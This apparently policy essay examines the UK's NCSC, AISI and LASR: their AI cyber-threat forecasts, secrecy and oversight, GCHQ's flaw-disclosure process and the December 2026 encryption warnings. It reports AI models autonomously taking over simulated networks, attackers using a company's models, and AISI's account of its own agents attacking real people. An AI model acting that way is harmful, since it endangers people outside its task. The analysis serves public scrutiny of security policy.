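Secret intelligence seems to have added little to what was publicly known about what models can do. AISI published its results on Mythos Preview in April and May, before the Five Eyes alert in June. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, which the NCSC helps to run, based its claim of a "step-change" on released models and AISI's evaluations. A RUSI commentary drew on other public evidence, including a Stanford study in which an AI system beat most human professionals at certain kinds of authorised hacking on a live network. The commentary predicted that the capability would spread well beyond one company's model.

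Intelligence should be more useful for learning what attackers are doing, and there is some evidence that it was. The NCSC wrote in January 2024 that all types of attacker, including states, were already using AI. Three weeks later, Microsoft and OpenAI published the first detailed account of hackers linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea using their models. The NCSC was slightly ahead of the public, but the companies may have told it beforehand.

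Some judgements could hardly have come from open sources. In 2024 the analysts saw a realistic possibility that highly capable states had enough malware to train an AI model to write more that could evade security filters. Outsiders couldn't check that then and still can't. They also mostly can't check Horne's statement, quoted in The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against British infrastructure, because testing a model can't reveal a government's intentions. American agencies had, though, publicly reported in 2024 that Chinese hackers were hiding inside American infrastructure networks.

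The NCSC may be most useful when it reports which kinds of attack it hasn't seen. A firm that investigates a few dozen break-ins a year can't infer much from not having seen one, but the NCSC received 1,831 reports in the last review year and can also draw on GCHQ's intelligence. Its statement that it hasn't seen a fully autonomous attack is therefore informative, and it is more credible because it weakens the NCSC's own case for urgency.

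Even so, a company exposed the most important known case. Anthropic caught the Chinese group because the attackers were using its servers, where it could see their requests. AI companies will lose this source of information if attackers move to models they can download and run themselves. Intelligence agencies would then have a bigger advantage over everyone else than they have had so far.

### Too loud or too late?

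Ciaran Martin, who founded the NCSC, is a good source for the argument that officials overstate the danger. In an interview with Computer Weekly (*Ciaran Martin*, 2025), he recalled "a lot of hype in the past" about coming catastrophe. He thought it had made company bosses feel helpless, as people did about nuclear war, and so less likely to act. He didn't believe AI gave attackers "magic new tools", but he did think it greatly lowered the cost of doing something disruptive.

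The NCSC's publicity gives him some support. The headline of its November press release has Britain "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", but the review behind it called this "highly likely", which leaves a 10–20% chance that it won't happen. The NCSC (2024) annual review said that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks "at a huge cost", but that cost is very hard to separate from the cost of ordinary crime. The centre's new forecast of AI-powered ransomware is also loose enough to come true easily, since an attack might count if the criminal had asked a chatbot to tidy up his code. States can also attack infrastructure without AI. Britain and the EU blamed Russia's FSB for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have cut off 500,000 people.

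Others were too relaxed. After AISI's first test of Mythos Preview, the law firm Stephenson Harwood wrote in *That Mythos moment* that the institute had "debunked extreme fears" because the model was not yet a push-button cyber-weapon. Less than eight months later, a model took over a much harder network with no human help. That test had its own weaknesses, but the firm's reassurance has held up less well than the NCSC's warnings.

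The criticism that the NCSC warned too late rests mainly on its 2025 assessment. A hospital setting a three-year IT budget that spring could have concluded from it that machine-speed attacks were a problem for 2028 and put off replacing its old servers. Within a year, an AI model had taken over a simulated company by itself. The NCSC called for much greater urgency only after Anthropic had publicly shown what Mythos Preview could do.

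Both complaints are fair. The NCSC underestimated what the models could do and, in 2026 at least, seemed to expect attackers to adopt them faster than they have. Forecasts based on what attackers already do tend to miss sudden jumps in the technology, while those based on test results tend to predict attacks too early.

For most organisations the error makes little practical difference. Following the NCSC's basic advice to keep devices up to date, limit administrators' access and back up important files would prevent many current attacks, whether or not they use AI. Timing matters much more for Cyber Shield, whose agents are worth their cost mainly if attacks become too fast for people to handle.

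## Secrecy and accountability

The NCSC publishes its forecasts without the evidence behind them, so readers mostly have to take them on trust. Unlike ordinary public bodies, the NCSC doesn't have to reply to freedom of information requests. Anyone can ask Ofgem about its cyber security work, for example, and Ofgem normally has 20 working days to answer or give a legal reason for refusing.

### What an outsider can ask for

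The Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers government departments and thousands of other public bodies, but Parliament left out MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so it is outside the Act too.

Asking another body for the NCSC's information doesn't help much. Section 23 of the Freedom of Information Act exempts anything that came from GCHQ, the NCSC's parent body, or relates to it, whoever holds it. Officials don't have to weigh secrecy against the public interest in disclosure, as they do with many other exemptions. If the NCSC emails a hospital about a break-in and a journalist asks the hospital for the email, the hospital can refuse even if the email is harmless and would help other hospitals. It can often refuse to confirm that the email exists.

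AISI has to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act because it is an ordinary part of the Cabinet Office. It can refuse if an answer would harm a company's commercial interests, break a confidence or endanger national security. Section 23 of the Act may also apply, since AISI built its simulated networks in consultation with the NCSC.

The Freedom of Information Act covers LASR partners such as Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and the Foreign Office, but not Plexal, the private company that runs most of LASR's visible activity. Because GCHQ is also a partner, even Oxford might be able to withhold LASR papers under section 23.

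### Oversight by Parliament

The main check on GCHQ is the Intelligence and Security Committee, nine MPs and peers who can see secret material. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, they oversee the spending, administration, policy and, within limits, operations of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. They can examine the NCSC because it is part of GCHQ.

The committee sends its reports to the Prime Minister before publication, and the Prime Minister can have passages removed if they would damage the agencies' work. Asterisks mark the removed passages in the published version. Ministers can also withhold some sensitive information from the committee, and it can't normally examine ongoing operations. In 2025 it complained that its staff worked within the Cabinet Office, one of the departments it oversees.

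This oversight works better for some questions than others. The members could ask the NCSC why its 2024 forecast underestimated rented AI models, and see the intelligence behind the forecast. They are less likely to notice a technical mistake that an academic would spot in a published paper. Their best-known inquiries have been about hostile states such as Russia, China and Iran. The nine members are politicians with other jobs, and they can't examine everything GCHQ does.

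AISI's overseers work mostly in public. A select committee can question its staff on camera, as the House of Commons science committee could when AISI belonged to DSIT. LASR has no committee of its own, so MPs have to question ministers about it, and the answers in 2024 and 2025 were short.

### The fund that pays for LASR

LASR's first £8.22 million came from the Integrated Security Fund, which publishes considerable detail about some of its programmes. Its summaries give each programme's purpose and duration, the organisations that carry it out and the amounts they receive. The UK government's *UK Integrated Security Fund (UKISF) Programme Summary*, for example, lists a grant of £9,475 to a body called the Peace Fund for a Better Future.

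LASR received more than 850 times as much, but it doesn't seem to have a published summary. The UK government's *Integrated Security Fund* (2026) gives two main reasons why the fund withholds some programmes: protecting national security, and the safety of the people, partners and governments involved. The second reason clearly makes sense for an activist in a dictatorship, but it is much weaker for Oxford University, which has announced its part in LASR on its own website.

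The gap may come from habit rather than a decision to hide anything. The fund's predecessor published five cyber summaries for 2022 to 2023, covering Africa, Georgia, India, the Indo-Pacific and a global programme, according to the UK government's *Conflict, Stability and Security Fund*. The summaries began as a way to account for work abroad, and officials may never have started writing them for work at home. But habit does little to justify the gap, because the fund now pays for a good deal of domestic work.

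The fund's accounts don't show LASR's spending separately, because they put all cyber and technology work on one line. The UK government's *Integrated Security Fund annual report 2024 to 2025* (2025) puts that line at £124.57 million and doesn't mention LASR. The fund set aside £99 million for 2025–26, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). Dan Jarvis, the security minister, then announced £118.5 million for 2026–27, falling to £100.5 million two years later (Jarvis, 2026). If LASR had spent its whole grant in the first year, it would have made up less than 7% of the line, so the total could change by several times LASR's budget without outsiders knowing what had happened to LASR.

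Jarvis also gave cross-government boards control of the money from April 2026, which he said would bring greater accountability. That may help ministers track the spending, but taxpayers still see only a single figure. They can send the fund a freedom of information request because it is part of the Cabinet Office, but officials can again use the section 23 exemption.

### Universities with secret partners

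British universities are charities, and under charity law they are expected to share the useful results of their research. Academics also need publications to get jobs. But an intelligence agency that pays for research may want to keep it secret.

Universities have dealt with this conflict before. The Heilbronn Institute, a partnership between the University of Bristol and GCHQ, employs mathematicians who spend half their time on GCHQ's problems and half on their own research, which they publish. This works well for the mathematicians, but outsiders see only the published research and can't tell whether the secret work was worth the money.

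LASR could divide its work in a similar way. A doctoral student could publish a general method for proving that a model resists small changes to a picture, while a cleared member of staff tested it on a classified system. Sponsors also often ask to see a paper before publication to have secrets removed. This is reasonable if they have a month to object, but not if they can block the paper for good. LASR's partners haven't published the terms they agreed, or a list of papers that would show how the terms work in practice.

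The Turing's 2024 call for AI security research, issued before LASR's launch, suggests how pressure to publish less could arise. It invited "novel research ideas", but for a programme that worked closely with government agencies and aimed at "deployable" tools within a few years (Innovate UK). An agency is more likely to want secrecy for a working tool than for a theorem, so if LASR's sponsors push it towards tools, they will probably also push it to publish less.

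### What AISI keeps back

AISI is the most open of the three bodies. It publishes test results, the research it wants to fund and its grants. AISI says its Challenge Fund offers researchers anywhere in the world up to £200,000 per project. It also published a detailed account of its own agents' attacks on real people in 2026. The NCSC and LASR have never had to publish a comparable account.

The AI Security Institute doesn't publish everything about its testing. Its first test results, published in May 2024, identified the five models by colour instead of name. It now names many of the models it tests, but the detailed terms on which companies give it access don't seem to be public. Readers therefore can't tell whether a developer may see a report before publication, ask for changes or delay it.

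Some results are also dangerous to publish. If AISI found that a model could help with a particular step in growing a virus, a full account would tell a terrorist which model to use and what to ask it. The institute can publish a score without the questions. If the questions were public, developers could also train on them, deliberately or not, and later scores would mean less.

| | NCSC | LASR | AISI |
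|---|---|---|---|
| Has to answer freedom of information requests | No | Some partners do | Yes, with exemptions |
| Scrutiny in Parliament | Intelligence and Security Committee, mostly in private | Questions to ministers | Select committees and questions to ministers |
| Publishes | Guidance, forecasts and totals of serious incidents | Programmes for small firms and most of their participants | Test results, research, grants and an account of its own failure |
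| Keeps back | Evidence for its forecasts | Spending, private investment and publication terms | Terms of access to models, and dangerous details |

### Why the agencies want secrecy

The agencies' best argument for secrecy is that some information stops being useful once it is public. If the NCSC explained how it knew that a hostile state was planning to use AI against a British water company, the state's hackers would change their phones, servers or contacts, and the NCSC might not be able to give another warning. People outside the agencies cannot judge how serious that loss would be, which is why the agencies would rather make their case to nine cleared politicians than to the public.

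Newly found flaws also need to be kept secret, at least for a while. The usual practice is to tell the supplier privately and publish once a fix is ready. In May 2019 the NCSC reported a flaw in older versions of Windows to Microsoft, which released a patch before criminals could build a worm like WannaCry to exploit it. If the flaw had been announced first, hackers would probably have exploited it before hospitals could protect their systems.

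Much of what GCHQ knows comes from allied agencies, which share secrets on the understanding that it won't pass them on without permission. In 2010 the Court of Appeal published a summary of American intelligence about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a detainee who had lived in Britain, and officials worried that the United States would share less afterwards. Britain gets far more intelligence from the Five Eyes than it could collect alone, so it has good reason to protect its partners' secrets.

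Companies also give the NCSC information, and a firm that has just lost its customers' data will talk more freely if its emails can't appear in a newspaper. The NCSC doesn't pass such details to the data protection regulator without first asking for the firm's consent. The exemption for GCHQ means that the public learns somewhat less about particular attacks, but the NCSC hears about more of them.

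This argument justifies withholding sources, unfixed flaws and confidential reports, but not the whole budget of a university research programme or how many forecasts proved wrong.

### What secrecy costs

Mistakes last longer when outsiders cannot read the analysis. If the NCSC's analysts had published the reasoning behind their 2024 forecast, someone at an AI company might have pointed out that hackers could rent a model instead of training one.

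Secrecy can also keep useful ideas from the people who need them. In the early 1970s, GCHQ's James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson worked out public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. GCHQ did not tell the public until 1997, by which time American academics had reinvented it and built an industry on it. The delay did little harm only because other people had the same ideas within a few years.

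GCHQ has sometimes been more open. In 2014 its researchers published a quantum attack on Soliloquy, a lattice encryption scheme they had designed and abandoned. Academics built on the result and learned which kinds of lattice problem to avoid.

The most serious objection is that GCHQ has a conflict of interest. It protects British computers and also breaks into foreign ones, and both kinds of computer use the same software. If its experts find a flaw in a popular router, its defenders want the maker to fix it, but its spies may want to use it. The NCSC says publicly that unfixed flaws put hospitals at risk, while GCHQ, its parent agency, may be deliberately leaving some unfixed.

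WannaCry shows the harm that keeping software flaws secret can cause. The worm used a tool that the American National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's closest partner, had built to exploit a flaw in Windows. The NSA had reportedly kept the flaw secret for more than five years. It warned Microsoft only after somebody stole the tool, so hospitals had weeks instead of years to install the patch.

Germany and France keep their cyber defence agencies outside their foreign intelligence services, so the defenders don't answer to an intelligence chief. Britain could do the same, but its defenders would lose easy access to GCHQ's experts. Separation also wouldn't remove the conflict, because the intelligence service would still find flaws and might never tell the defenders about them.

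### How GCHQ decides whether to disclose a flaw

GCHQ published an account of its "equities process", which it uses to decide whether to disclose security flaws, in November 2018. GCHQ starts from the view that disclosing a flaw is in the national interest, and its staff have to make a case for keeping one secret.

If GCHQ found a flaw in a router used by both a hostile defence ministry and 200,000 British homes, a panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC, would first discuss whether to disclose it. If the panel couldn't agree to disclose it, the question would go to a board, usually chaired by someone from the NCSC. A committee under the NCSC's chief executive checks that the process is working and advises on hard cases.

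Officials deciding whether to keep a flaw secret ask what could be done to protect British homes, how much intelligence the flaw would provide and whether GCHQ could get that intelligence another way. They also estimate how likely somebody else is to find the flaw and how much harm that would do. If they keep it secret, they must review the decision within a year. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who supervises the agencies' use of surveillance, reviews the process.

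This is better than leaving the decision to intelligence officers, and the NCSC has a strong say in it. But everybody who takes part works in government, and most work in intelligence. The router's owners aren't represented, and GCHQ doesn't regularly publish how many flaws it keeps. Christopher Soghoian, an American privacy researcher, argues that people outside the national security agencies should take part in such decisions and that the American process favours secrecy (Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). His argument for including outsiders applies to Britain too.

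AI has made GCHQ's process for reviewing the flaws it keeps secret look slow. In 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws each year. At that rate, the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw within five years is about 25% (1 − 0.943⁵). If AI raised the yearly rate to 50%, an illustrative figure, the five-year chance would be 97%, and a flaw kept at one annual review would have an even chance of being found by somebody else before the next. GCHQ would then have much less reason to keep flaws, and would need to review its decisions every month or two.

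GCHQ also exempts some flaws, including those a partner has already considered under a similar process and then shared. This exemption could matter a great deal for the discoveries that became known in December 2026.

### The encryption warnings of December 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on a kind of lattice cryptography. The new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to resist future quantum computers, also rely on lattices. Because the research was public, the NCSC could assess it publicly. The NCSC said that the work doesn't threaten the new standards and that organisations should keep to their existing timetables (Woollacott 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

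On 2 December three American agencies announced that AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use", though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA told the operators of America's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption at once. It also listed cryptographic methods for operators to find and remove, without saying whether any of them was broken (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*).

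According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Alexander Martin, 2026), Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed to journalists the next day that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's published attack. He didn't expect criminals to be able to use it and said the public shouldn't worry about their bank accounts. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. The Prime Minister's office agreed with the American assessment, according to *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026).

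Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He said questions about who made it and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

If the NSA had already considered the matter, Britain's equities process might not have applied, so GCHQ may never have made a decision of its own. It is also unclear whether a process designed for flaws in products covers an attack on the mathematics of encryption. Soghoian doubts that the American process does.

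Experts tried to work out the rest. Eamonn Postlethwaite, a cryptographer at King's College London, gave several plausible explanations in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies*. He said somebody might have found a faster attack for ordinary computers, which would be fairly serious if the attack were efficient. They might instead have found a better quantum attack, or a better way to correct a quantum computer's errors, so that a smaller quantum computer would be enough. He said no public information made any of these more likely than the others. In the same collection, Vladi Sassone of the University of Southampton said he understood the weaknesses to be theoretical and too expensive to exploit at present.

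Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, was willing to guess. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. These curves protect a great deal of web traffic. A website picks a secret number k and publishes a point Q, which it gets by adding a standard point P to itself k times:

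Q = kP

Calculating Q from k is quick, but finding k from Q is extremely hard. On a 256-bit curve, the best publicly known method for an ordinary computer takes about √(2²⁵⁶) = 2¹²⁸ steps. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years.

The danger would depend on how many steps an attack still needed. If the discovery cut the work to 2¹⁰⁰ steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but the same machine would still need about 40,000 years. At 2⁸⁰ steps it would need two weeks. A government might pay for that to read one important conversation, while a criminal gang would find phishing easier. That would fit Whitehouse's remark that the threat belongs to "the domain of national security".

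Valsorda noticed that the NSA accepted larger curves and RSA keys as a stopgap but left out the 256-bit curves. His inference is reasonable, and the security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him something similar about one of these curves. But the NSA's current rules don't approve any of the listed methods for national security systems, so it might have told operators to remove them anyway.

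In 2015 the NSA dropped 256-bit curves from the methods it approves for classified information. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the agency already knew of the weakness. The evidence is thin, since an agency that guards secrets for decades has other reasons to prefer longer keys. Whitehouse called the discovery new, but he had heard about it from the NSA, so he may not be able to rule the theory out, and neither can anyone else without access to classified files.

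The agencies told the world to change its encryption, so they were more likely trying to help defenders without helping attackers than protecting their own ability to read traffic. The encryption in millions of devices cannot be replaced quietly, the way a supplier can patch a program, so the agencies had to warn the public. They may have thought that naming the algorithm would tell hostile states where to look.

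That advantage didn't last long. Valsorda published his guess on the day of the American announcement, and any foreign intelligence agency could read it, but engineers with old equipment and small budgets needed an official answer. A hospital that has some devices on 256-bit curves and others on long RSA keys would like to know which to replace first. Soghoian worries that panic will lead to a rushed and expensive upgrade that takes important systems offline.

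The official advice was also hard to act on. The NCSC called for urgent action but kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for the most important systems. Whitehouse explained that organisations had been treating the deadlines as more optional than the NCSC intended. According to Soghoian, the American standards agency, NIST, promised a faster timetable. If the discovery justifies an earlier deadline in the United States, the NCSC should explain why it doesn't in Britain.

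The agencies could have told defenders more without publishing the attack. They could have named the affected algorithms and said roughly how hard the attack is, such as "a large government could read one message a month". Outside cryptographers could have checked the work under a promise of secrecy. Anthropic similarly showed its lattice results to a panel of cryptographers before publishing them, and the panel later released its own assessment. Some academics seem to know about the unpublished findings, but Soghoian understands that they are sworn to secrecy, so they can't correct the rumours.

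By 5 December, the blogger Zvi (2026) had reported in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that the findings came from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it was an exaggeration to say encryption had been "cracked". Since two companies made such discoveries at about the same time, a third may soon do the same, and it might not tell a government first. If the method becomes public, anyone will be able to count the steps and check whether Whitehouse was right about the criminals.
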